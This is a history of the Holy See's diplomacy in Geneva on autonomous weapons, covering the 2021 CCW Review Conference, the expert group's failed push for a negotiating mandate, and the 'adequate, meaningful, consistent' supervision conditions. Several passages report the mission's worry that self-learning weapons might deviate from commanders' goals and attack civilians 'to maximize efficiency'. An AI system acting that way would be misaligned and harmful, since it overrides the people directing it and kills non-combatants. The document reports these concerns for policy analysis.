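# The Holy See's Geneva mission on autonomous weapons, 2021–2023: the Sixth CCW Review Conference and Archbishop Nwachukwu's term

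## Who spoke for the Holy See in Geneva, and in what forum?

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church. Since 2013 its diplomats in Geneva have objected to autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They have done so mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. About every five years the treaty's parties hold a Review Conference to review the treaty and set its future work. At the sixth, in December 2021, the Holy See wanted the parties to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but they did not agree to do so. It also wanted a moratorium on developing and using the weapons until there was an agreement.

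On 17 December 2021, the day the conference closed, Pope Francis named Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu, a Nigerian in the papal diplomatic service, to head the Holy See's mission in Geneva. Nwachukwu held the post until March 2023. Msgr. John Putzer, not Nwachukwu, gave the mission's 2021 speeches as chargé d'affaires, the title of a diplomat who runs a mission while it has no head.

### An observer at the UN, a full party to the treaty

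"The Vatican" is used loosely for both Vatican City State and the Holy See. Vatican City State is a territory of about half a square kilometre in Rome, whose sovereignty Italy recognised in the Lateran Treaty of 1929. The Holy See is the pope together with the offices through which he governs the Church. The Holy See, rather than Vatican City State, exchanges ambassadors, and it continued to send and receive envoys between 1870 and 1929, when the popes had no territory of their own. Lawyers therefore usually treat it as a subject of international law in its own right, though an unusual one.

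Governments have been less sure that the Holy See belongs in organisations of states. CNEWA's *The Holy See at the United Nations*, a history from a Catholic aid agency, recounts that France, Great Britain and to some extent the United States opposed the Holy See joining the League of Nations, and it never became a member. The same doubts about its legal status returned when governments founded the UN. The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the UN since 1964. Its delegates can speak but not vote in the General Assembly, and the head of each of its UN missions has the title Permanent Observer.

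Any "State" that did not sign the CCW when it was open for signature, in 1981 and 1982, may accede to it, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025), a list kept by UNODA, the UN disarmament office. The Holy See is one of the 128 parties listed. It acceded on 22 July 1997 and accepted all three of the original protocols, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. The treaty entered into force for the Holy See six months later, on 22 January 1998, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons*. The Holy See has also joined the Geneva Conventions and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, according to Vatican City State's *Accession to international conventions*.

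Despite his title, the Holy See's "Permanent Observer" represents a party to the CCW at its meetings, with the same standing as Russia or the United States and the same ability to object to decisions. Statehood still matters for membership, though. After Palestine acceded in January 2015, Canada and Israel both wrote to the UN that Palestine was not a state and could not join. Canada added that the parties decide such questions for themselves, not the UN official who keeps the treaty. On that view, the Holy See's place in the CCW depends on the other parties' willingness to treat it as they treat states.

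The Holy See, which has no army to speak of, gave its reasons for joining the CCW in a declaration when it acceded. It called the treaty an important instrument of humanitarian law but described the recent changes to its landmine protocol as "insufficient and inadequate". It said it was joining to support every effort towards an effective ban on anti-personnel mines. Other governments were already negotiating that ban outside the CCW. The Holy See signed the resulting Mine Ban Treaty on 4 December 1997, less than five months after its accession to the CCW, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019). It had entered the CCW while openly asking for more than the other parties had been able to agree on, and it took much the same position on autonomous weapons two decades later.

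### How the CCW works

The CCW's prohibitions are in its protocols, while the main text contains general rules on scope, joining and amendment. A UN conference adopted the convention on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. The three original protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties have since added one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, so the number of parties varies by protocol. UNODA counts 121 parties to Protocol I and 99 to Protocol V.

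The blinding-laser protocol is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The parties adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998 (vLex, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*). It banned blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be added to the CCW in the same way.

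The treaty also has weaknesses. When China signed in 1981, it complained that the treaty had no provision for supervising or verifying violations, "thus weakening its binding force", and France and Italy made similar complaints. More important for this history, the parties decide by consensus. A decision passes only when no party objects, so a few determined opponents can block a large majority. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the 2022 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a small example. In 2021 most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard for the human role in using these weapons. Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who opposed the phrase, and it stayed out of the agreed language.

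The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has led the talks, and every CCW party, including the Holy See, can take part. The group worked under two-year mandates, which the parties worded cautiously. At first the group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". In 2019 the parties widened the mandate a little, so that the group could also consider, clarify and possibly develop parts of the rules that apply to the weapons. That year the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, among them that international humanitarian law (the law that limits how wars are fought, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants) applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans, not machines, remain responsible for their use.

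The group never had a negotiating mandate in those years, meaning a decision by the parties that instructs a body to negotiate a legal text and not only discuss the subject. This reflected a disagreement that, according to Bruun, divided the group from the start. Some states thought existing law was clear enough, while others thought these weapons needed new rules, and many of those states wanted the rules to be binding.

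The matter was pressing by 2021 because the group's mandate was due to run out around the time of the Review Conference. The group met in Geneva for twenty days between August and December, more than in any earlier year, under a Belgian chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve. The Review Conference ran from 13 to 17 December in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, with the French ambassador Yann Hwang presiding, according to UNODA. States could raise the subject again at the parties' annual meetings, but the next Review Conference would not take place until 2026, according to the list of meetings in Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*.

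### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons have no agreed legal definition. Diplomats and reporters often use one from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which the Catholic news site Crux quoted in 2018: "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The critical functions are selecting and attacking a target, so a weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous.

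Crux called the land mine the first autonomous weapon, because it explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone deciding at that moment to attack. By that definition, armies have had autonomous weapons for generations. In August 2021, Stickings (2021) reported in *Vatican gives warning about killer robots lacking 'humanity and public conscience'* that, according to experts, fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The two claims are compatible because they concern different classes of weapon. The difference matters a good deal for a treaty. A government can support a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons without giving anything up if it reads the phrase so narrowly that it excludes every weapon the government has or plans to develop.

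In 2021, the expert group's chair took up an idea from France and Germany and suggested that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons as inherently unlawful and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that a workable rule could depend on how autonomous a weapon is. Their doubts are understandable because autonomy comes in degrees, and a weapon might search for targets by itself in one mode and wait for an operator in another.

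The parties also argued over the word "lethal". The group officially deals with "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and India, Israel and Russia were among the few that insisted on keeping the word. Most delegations wanted to drop it. They pointed out that weapons not designed to kill can still break humanitarian law, and that a treaty confined to lethal systems would not cover such weapons.

Chile was among those that saw no need to settle any of this beforehand, because the parties could work out the characteristics of the weapons once treaty negotiations had begun. There is a good practical case for that, since under consensus a state that wants no treaty can prolong a preliminary debate about definitions for as long as it likes. The argument against it is that states are reluctant to promise to negotiate about a category that has not been defined, particularly when they may already own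 weapons that fall within it.

### The mission before 2021

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then head of the Geneva mission, raised the subject on 14 November 2013 at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. Tomasi (2013), in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, supported the meeting president's plan for a mandate "to start thinking about these important and urgent matters", and the talks began the following year. He objected that automated systems cannot make moral judgments over life and death. He spent most of the speech, however, on armed drones, which a human still fires remotely, and feared that even there human involvement could become minimal if operators lacked the training and time to decide well. His successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, went much further on 22 November 2018. He asked the parties for "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting" autonomous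 weapons, as they had done with other weapons, and argued for acting before the weapons became "the reality of tomorrow's warfare", according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). In Crux's account, the precedents were the ban on land mines and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Neither is a CCW agreement, and blinding lasers would have been a better comparison.

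### Who held the post, and who gave the speeches

On 5 June 2021 the pope made Jurkovič nuncio (papal ambassador) in Canada, as the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 05.06.2021* (2021) announced. The Geneva mission then had no head for just over six months, a period that included all twenty of the expert group's meeting days that year and the Review Conference up to its final day.

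Putzer spoke for the Holy See during the gap. Stickings names him as its speaker at the expert group in August. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, a report for the Holy See's news service, names him as the speaker on autonomous weapons at the Review Conference on Wednesday 15 December. The day before, he had given the conference a more general statement on military spending and conventional arms, which Zengarini (2021) also covered in *Holy See*.

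Two days after the speech on autonomous weapons, the Holy See Press Office (2021) published Nwachukwu's appointment. He had served at the Geneva mission as a counsellor from 2002 to 2006. He was then chief of protocol at the Secretariat of State, the Holy See's central diplomatic office, from 2007 to 2012, and afterwards nuncio in Nicaragua and, from 2017, in a group of Caribbean countries. He was still nuncio in the Caribbean according to the bulletin of 17 December 2021, though some biographical summaries incorrectly start his Geneva post in 2017.

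Archbishop Nwachukwu did not present his letter of nomination to the head of the UN's Geneva office until March 2022, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Observer of Holy See Presents Letter of Nomination* (2022). A year later, the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 15.03.2023* (2023) announced his transfer to the Dicastery for Evangelization, the Vatican department for missionary work, as secretary of one of its two sections. The Geneva post was vacant again until 21 June 2023, when the pope named Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, then nuncio in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 21.06.2023* (2023). Balestrero presented his letter that September, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Observer of the Holy See Presents Letter of Nomination* (2023).

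Putzer therefore gave the speeches of August and December 2021. For statements from the winter of 2021–22 or from between March and September 2023, the date alone does not identify the speaker. Press reports do not always name the speaker either. The National Catholic Reporter's *'Killer robots' pose threat to innocent civilians* (2021), for example, attributes the statement of 3 August 2021 to the mission as a whole. The working paper on autonomous weapons submitted to the Review Conference bears only the Holy See's name.

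This uncertainty has a limited effect on our understanding of the policy, because the mission's diplomats speak for the Holy See and reuse its language. In 2018 Jurkovič encouraged governments "to continue on the path it has taken for the reduction of human suffering", almost the exact wording of the 1997 accession declaration. In the same speech he warned that conventional weapons were turning into "weapons of mass displacement". Putzer made nearly the same remark to the Review Conference on 14 December 2021.

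## What did the Holy See ask for in 2021, and on what grounds?

The Holy See's mission made statements on each of the first three days of the expert group's August 2021 meeting. On 3 August it singled out swarms of small "kamikaze" drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Catholic News Agency's *Vatican* (2021) quotes the mission's reasons for fearing them in cities. A drone trained to recognise targets on a limited set of examples may have a bias that nobody has noticed, and nobody will catch its mistakes without supervising it directly. The mission thought a swarm made this worse because its behaviour is partly random, so the drones could injure people excessively or indiscriminately, which humanitarian law forbids.

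Such weapons were already in development. Catholic News Agency cites a Forbes report from that June about a US Army project to develop a missile that would release mini-drones to find and destroy vehicles, large guns and ammunition stores. It also cites Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in unmanned weapons, who argued in 2020 that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction.

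Bruun reports that other delegations, including Austria, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, feared that targeting by algorithm would amplify social bias, while Russia and the United States thought it premature to include the subject in agreed recommendations. The Holy See's concern about bias is narrower and harder to dispute, because a system trained on too few pictures of lorries will misjudge them whatever the prejudices of the society that built it.

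The same statement raised a second danger, unpredictability. According to Catholic News Service's *Vatican* (2021), the mission warned that weapons able to learn or reprogram themselves might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants "in order to maximize efficiency". Better training data would not necessarily prevent that, because such a weapon might identify civilians correctly and attack them anyway. The mission also argued that humanitarian law calls for "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment", and that morality forbids some acts that the law does not.

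On 4 August the mission said that moral judgment is "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and that no one can program it into a machine. It asked for "meaningful human control", the term most delegations preferred, and for a cautious, preventive approach. The next day it raised the risks of an arms race and of greater inequality and instability.

### The three conditions

In December the mission turned these objections into a standard in its working paper for the Review Conference, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. UNODA lists the paper as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, in English only, dated 20 December 2021, three days after the conference closed.

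Two secondhand accounts describe the paper's contents. Zengarini reports a 15 December speech in which Putzer set out the same ideas, and the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales quotes and paraphrases the paper in *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*. The explanations of the conditions below therefore come from Putzer or the bishops, and the paper's wording may differ.

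The central demand was for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". Each adjective has its own content.

Supervision is *adequate* if it preserves ethical principles and ensures that the weapon complies with humanitarian law. As the bishops paraphrase it, a human operator must manage the system because applying the law requires an understanding of context and nuance that algorithms cannot capture.

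*Meaningful* is the vaguest of the three. Putzer said it implies that "reference to the human person" must guide the research, development and use of weapons, even where no specific law applies. The bishops take this to mean human input at every stage, which is a different demand, because engineers could provide that input and still build a weapon that treats people as mere objects.

Supervision is *consistent* if the weapon can never go against the main purpose or result that its commanders have set. The idea goes back at least to de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's collection *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2017). Two members of the mission's staff warned in its editorial that "innovative" machines might depart from the objectives set by political or military leaders. The Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert explains in the same volume that such machines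 learn for themselves or rewrite their own code.

The Holy See's working paper of April 2016 had been more exact. Mauri's *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a legal article that follows the mission's statements up to 2019, summarises the working paper's test for significant human control. A person must at least be able to call off the attack, the operator must know all the courses of action open to the machine, and the environment must be known and completely circumscribed. An inspector could check a weapon against that list. Governments would find the 2021 adjectives easier to accept and to interpret as they pleased.

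### A treaty, a moratorium and an organisation for AI

In December, the Holy See asked for negotiations on a legally binding instrument that would secure this supervision, and for a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons until there was one. It also proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence.

Neither Putzer's speech nor the bishops' paraphrase specifies which weapons the treaty should ban outright. The 2017 editorial was clearer, calling for a ban on researching and developing armed robots with no human supervision of their programming, piloting or learning. It did not object to autonomous weapons that a human still supervises.

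Verification is a serious difficulty for both the treaty and the moratorium. *Push to ban 'killer robots' gets a boost from the Vatican* (Sadowski, 2021) quotes Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general and a Catholic who teaches the ethics of technology at Notre Dame. He said that a treaty is only useful if someone can verify it, and that verifying the use of AI inside a weapon would be almost impossible. A moratorium on development would be even harder to police, because much of the work is software. Jonathan Frerichs of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International drew a comparison with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which he thought worth having even though the nuclear powers have not joined it. His comparison supports a treaty as a way to set a norm, but does not show that anyone could enforce it.

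Latiff preferred existing law, in particular Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of each new weapon. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) states that the country is not a party to that protocol and does not regard the article as customary law. The United States, one of the main developers of these weapons, reviews its weapons as a matter of practice, so the safeguard Latiff relied on is there a policy that the government could change.

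Putzer said the AI organisation would facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses and ensure the right of all states to take part. The phrase closely follows Article IV of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, to which the Holy See belongs. Under that treaty, access to civilian nuclear technology is part of what most states receive for giving up nuclear weapons. The new organisation could offer a similar benefit to countries without large AI industries. But the nuclear system also has inspectors, and Putzer's description mentions only the exchange of information, so the proposal does not address Latiff's objection.

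### The August swarm against the December conditions

Suppose an army releases forty drones over a city district to destroy enemy mortar crews. The drones have learned to recognize mortar crews from a few thousand images, most taken in open country. An officer sets the boundaries of the district and a time limit, and can recall the whole swarm.

The supervision is not adequate, because forty drones choosing targets within seconds leave the officer no time to ask who else is in each street. Human Rights Watch (2025) later told the expert group that a kill switch gives meaningful control only if the operator has time to use it, and that pre-set limits are weaker the further ahead someone sets them. Lambert accepts geographical limits as a form of indirect supervision because they can keep a weapon away from places where civilians may be present, but a boundary drawn around an inhabited district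 keeps the drones in such a place. Supervision of the same swarm might well be adequate if it were sent against an armoured column in empty desert.

Whether the supervision is meaningful depends on whose explanation one uses. The army has met the bishops' standard if engineers, lawyers and officers took part at every stage. Putzer's standard is that concern for the human person must guide the work. Training the drones on rural images and then sending them into a city suggests that it did not, but an army could always claim that it did.

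A drone that mistakes a plumber carrying pipes for a mortar crew oddly meets the condition of consistency despite its terrible error, because it is still carrying out the purpose the officer prescribed. The condition fits the other danger the mission described in August, a weapon that begins to attack civilians because doing so is efficient. Taken literally, it is also very strict. No army can show that a weapon that keeps learning after its release lacks the *capacity* to depart from its orders, and even an ordinary guided missile can malfunction. A workable treaty would probably have to apply the condition more loosely, as a ban on weapons that can change their own goals or rules of engagement.

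The Holy See and the United States were closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the key issue as ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The two mainly disagreed over whether this is enough, and over how much a person must decide at the moment of attack.

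### Does a decision to kill require understanding?

Putzer gave one argument for all three conditions. He said that only humans can see the results of their actions and understand how cause leads to effect, while autonomous weapons "could never 'understand' the meaning of their actions".

The part about cause and effect is weak because it is a claim about what machines can do, and Mauri observes that such objections hold only until the technology improves. By 2018 US planners were already using software that estimated a strike's likely collateral damage in minutes instead of hours or days, according to the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018).

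Mauri finds a fuller version of the argument about meaning in the work of the philosopher Peter Asaro. For a killing to have meaning, someone must do it for a reason and a purpose. A machine can apply the conditions its programmers set without grasping the significance of the act, so on this view the death it causes is arbitrary, even if the victim was a lawful target. Mauri stresses that the Holy See would therefore still object to a weapon that obeyed every rule and left no doubt about who was accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross raised similar concerns without appealing to theology. Its 2018 paper on ethics, excerpted by the Arms Control Association, named the loss of human agency, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity, and suggested that together they might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people.

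The obvious reply is that the commander who deploys the machine makes the decision, not the machine, and remains responsible, as with any other weapon. The US commentaries argue this in detail, holding that a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do with autonomous weapons, that individuals are responsible for their own decisions, and that using a machine excuses no one.

This reply works well against the claim that responsibility vanishes, but it is less convincing alongside the commentaries' other proposals. The commentaries also propose that an operator may lawfully activate a weapon without intending to strike any specific target, provided that other rules are met, that the law judges the decision by what the operator knew at the time, and that harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Together, these rules allow a case in which a commander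 acts in good faith, the weapon kills a family, and nobody can be punished even though the commander is responsible. Archbishop Tomasi had warned of an "accountability vacuum" in 2014. Conventional weapons can produce the same result, for example when a bomb's guidance fails, but the vacuum could become much larger if armies routinely leave the choice of target to software whose errors they cannot foresee.

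Artillery is a harder case for the Holy See. Gunners who fire at map coordinates may kill people nobody has seen, yet few would call artillery unlawful for that reason. The best available distinction is that an officer chose where and when the artillery would strike, while no one chose the place or moment of the swarm's attack. But this is a difference of degree, and it supports limits on area and time at least as well as it supports a ban.

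### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The United States also argued that autonomy could make war less deadly for civilians. Its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits lists five ways:

- weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves when they have served their purpose
- software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians
- better estimates of an attack's effects
- automatic identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
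- machines that reduce the need to fire back at once in self-defence

The paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

Most of the paper's examples concern guidance towards a target that a human has selected, or information that helps a human decide. American aircraft, for instance, attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This shows the value of precision, but people chose the bridge as the target. The paper has better support for autonomy in defensive guns that shoot down incoming rockets and in submunitions that seek out armoured vehicles. Neither weapon picks out individual people in a crowd, which is the case that troubles the Holy See most.

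The claim was still disputed in 2021. Bruun reports that France, Japan and Russia joined the United States in arguing that humanitarian law does not expressly require human involvement and that delegating some tasks to machines could improve compliance. Austria, Brazil, the Holy See and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that compliance requires value judgments that no one can delegate to a machine. The English and Welsh bishops concede some points to the American side. They write that autonomous weapons may bring greater precision and fewer civilian deaths, and may reduce the part that fear and vengeance play on the battlefield, but they hold that human supervision matters more.

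Their reason comes from Tomasi's speech of 13 May 2014 to the CCW's first meeting of experts on the subject, which Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) printed in full. He said that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable", and that soldiers have an innate aversion to killing that sometimes shows in acts of mercy. Tomasi was willing to suppose that engineers could build an "ethical governor", a program that keeps a weapon within the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and avoiding disproportionate harm. He thought even that would not be enough, because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the decision to kill.

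This position is coherent, and better compliance figures cannot refute it, but it does not answer the American question. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battle, insisting on soldiers would mean more civilian deaths, and Tomasi does not say how many more deaths he would accept to keep the chance of mercy. He admits that people apply compassion imperfectly in war, but he does not weigh it against their cruelty and panic. The argument from mercy also has moral force at best because, as Mauri acknowledges, no legal rule obliges a soldier to spare a legitimate target.

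Tomasi made stronger arguments elsewhere in the speech. He predicted that large states would develop the weapons and others would copy them, and that governments would go to war more readily when their own soldiers were not at risk. He cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early. These arguments answer the American case on its own terms, because cleaner strikes do not save lives overall if there are many more of them. But they are predictions, and he offered little evidence for them beyond the history of earlier weapons.

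### Can the Martens Clause carry a ban?

Putzer linked meaningful supervision to the Martens Clause, the rule that people in war remain protected by the principles of humanity and public conscience where no specific treaty rule applies. The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates disagreed over whether civilians who took up arms against an occupier were lawful combatants or could be executed, and they adopted the deliberately vague clause as a compromise. The CCW repeats it in its preamble, so every party has accepted the wording. The dispute is over whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal.

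Mauri, who served in the Holy See's delegation to the expert group but writes in his own name, believes that the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in the Martens Clause bind directly where treaties and custom are silent. The clause lists them in addition to established custom, and they would be redundant if they only restated it. He also argues that what humanity requires develops over time. People long took it for granted that a human would deliberate before each use of lethal force against a person, and the requirement has become visible only now that machines threaten to remove that step. On this reasoning, autonomous killing is already unlawful, whether or not a treaty bans it.

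Mauri concedes that no one has ever outlawed a weapon on the basis of the Martens Clause alone. Courts have used it to confirm conclusions they could reach under other law, to support new interpretations, or to reject the inference that whatever a treaty does not forbid is allowed. The jurist Theodor Meron held that, except in extreme cases, humanity and conscience cannot by themselves delegitimise a weapon, especially a contested one. Mauri answers that a source of law either binds or does not, but the clause can bind everyone at all times and still settle very few cases, because it settles only those in which the demands of conscience are clear.

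They are not yet clear for autonomous weapons. Mauri quotes an admission, in a leading campaign report against the weapons, that neither experts nor the public have reached a consensus. He also draws on Antonio Cassese, an Italian international lawyer who thought the clause lets customary law form with less state practice than usual, provided that states' conviction is stronger. In 2021 several of the states most likely to build the weapons lacked that conviction. Mauri also accepts that the argument covers only human targets. It would not straightforwardly apply to drones that hunt vehicles and guns, like those in the US Army project, although such attacks may kill the crews.

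Mauri argues that a treaty would be useful even though he reads the clause as already banning autonomous killing, because a written prohibition is more certain and more likely to change what states do. The Holy See's diplomats claimed less for the clause than Mauri did. In 2018 they called it a "regulating compass" for the expert group, and in December 2021 Putzer invoked it as a guide for research, development and use in the absence of specific rules. The clause can support that more modest claim because it gives governments a reason to write a ban, though the ban would still need their consent.

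## Why did the 2021 Review Conference not agree to negotiate a treaty, and how did the Holy See respond?

Governments withheld that consent in two stages. On 8 December 2021 the expert group ended its work for the year without any substantive recommendation to the Review Conference. On 17 December the conference extended the talks without a negotiating mandate. Msgr. Putzer spoke between the two dates, so the disappointment he expressed was about the expert group's failure to agree on a recommendation.

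### The chair's plan

The expert group met from 3 to 13 August, from 24 September to 1 October and from 2 to 8 December, according to Reaching Critical Will (2021). Its chair, Ambassador Pecsteen, kept revising a single paper, trying to collect the points all delegations could accept.

Bruun describes growing support for a "two-tier" approach, under which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Most delegations, including Austria and the United States, wanted to base the rules on how an army uses a weapon rather than on how autonomous it is. They also seemed ready to ban any autonomous weapon that no one could use in compliance with humanitarian law. This conceded little, because using such a weapon is already illegal.

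States did not agree on proposals that would have required the military powers to give something up. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to limit autonomous weapons to attacking military objects, so that they could never target people. Attacks on people were also the Holy See's main concern. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines agreed with the Red Cross, but France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that the limit was legally workable, so resistance came from more than the states that campaigners usually blame.

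Pecsteen suggested that the parties move gradually. They would first record the progress so far in a legally non-binding political declaration, then give the expert group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty, described the draft as a mandate to "negotiate an instrument" in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021).

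An "instrument" can be a treaty or a code of conduct. Pecsteen deliberately left open the question that had divided the group from the start, urging delegations to embrace "constructive ambiguity". Even if every party had accepted his plan, the Holy See would have received less than it wanted, since the plan did not guarantee a binding result, and Bruun's account of it mentions no moratorium.

### Why the plan failed

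India, Turkey and the United States objected to the declaration as premature and too far-reaching, and wanted it to repeat only what the group had already agreed, such as the eleven guiding principles of 2019. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that such a declaration would ignore the progress made since then. Several delegations would accept a declaration only as a step towards something more. Switzerland was one of them, although it did not support a binding treaty.

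The proposed mandate had wider support, but its supporters wanted different things from it. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, the African Group and a new alliance of smaller states wanted the group to negotiate a legally binding text. The alliance began in 2021 with six members, including Costa Rica and the Philippines, and had thirteen by the end of the year. The United States warned on the last day that a mandate should not prejudge the outcome, and some delegations feared that the word "instrument" already did so. Russia rejected the whole plan and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged, and India also argued for a simple renewal.

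Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient but was willing to accept a non-binding manual or compendium of the rules. The United States thought it would be enough to clarify the law and add good practices, and it promoted a code of conduct. It also warned that regulating too early might lose the humanitarian benefits it attributed to autonomy. India found Pecsteen's paper too prescriptive and insisted that each state should decide how to review its weapons.

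The Russian argument is the weakest of these. If existing law already settled the matter, the parties should have been able to write down what it requires, but they could not even agree on whether it requires a human to be involved in an attack. The American argument is harder to dismiss because nobody in 2021 had much evidence about how such weapons would perform. But it concerns what a treaty should contain. Governments can negotiate a text that permits defensive guns and bans weapons that search for and attack people, and starting negotiations would not have obliged the United States to sign the result.

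By the evening of 8 December, little of Pecsteen's draft remained. The group agreed on a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had considered various proposals for conclusions and recommendations "but no consensus was reached". It made no recommendation about its future mandate. Pecsteen published the substance as a chairperson's summary, which carried less weight than an agreed text.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. According to Bruun, many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. Stop Killer Robots named India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a later account, SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Bruun's chapter, singled out India and Cuba for objecting to most of the draft. Cuba supported a treaty, but under consensus a party can block a text because it is too weak as well as because it is too strong.

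The speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* fit Bruun's emphasis on Russia. On the final day, Russia spoke fifteen times, more than any other delegation. The Holy See is listed as a speaker in August but not in September or December. It had stated its principles at the start of the process, and other delegations did the drafting.

### Five days in December

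Treaty supporters came to the Review Conference on Monday 13 December hoping it would do what the expert group had not. Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International gave Ambassador Hwang, the president, a petition with more than 17,000 signatures, according to Acheson (2021) in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 10*. (Ray Acheson followed the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a pacifist organisation that wants a ban.) The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "an ambitious plan". In a recorded statement, Peter Maurer (2021), president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a decision to start negotiations. He wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people, and strict limits on all others.

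Campaigners said that most states agreed with them. Human Rights Watch (2021) listed forty countries that had called for new law, including the Holy See and China, though China's entry was marked "on use only". The ban China favoured would let armies keep developing the weapons, which the Holy See's moratorium would not. The CCW had about 125 parties, so forty was about a third. Campaigners could claim a majority only by counting states that had endorsed a treaty solely through a regional group or the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. Dozens had done so, and Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* puts the total in favour at 68. A government that joins a bloc's statement may not press the point hard in a negotiation.

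The conference assigned the topic of autonomous weapons to the second of its two main committees. That committee's draft report went through three versions, dated 14, 16 and 17 December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. Delegations did much of the bargaining in private, and by Thursday 16 December they had a compromise, which Acheson (2021) quotes in full in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12*. The compromise dropped Pecsteen's word "instrument". The expert group was instead to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention", as well as "other options" related to the rules on autonomous weapons.

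Almost every delegation that spoke that afternoon regretted the text. Panama said the parties had to show genuine political will if they wanted to prove the CCW was the right forum. Palestine argued that delay helps developers by giving them time to keep working before any rules exist. Sri Lanka's delegate told the committee that the draft fell short and that the group needed a negotiating mandate (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka, 2021).

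The conference nevertheless adopted the same core wording on Friday, as UNODA's summary of the decision confirms. The UN issued the *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022), numbered CCW/CONF.VI/11, on 27 April 2022, according to the document's catalogue entry.

The mandate is vague. "Measures" could mean a treaty or a list of good practices. Supporters of a treaty could point to the mention of existing protocols, all of which are binding, and opponents to the "other options". Because the group could adopt nothing without consensus, the vagueness favoured the states that wanted no treaty. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, reports that experts did not regard the text as a mandate for substantive work on binding rules.

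The parties also gave the group only ten days of meetings in 2022, half as many as in 2021, although most delegations wanted fifteen or twenty. The group met on 7–11 March and 25–29 July, according to the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

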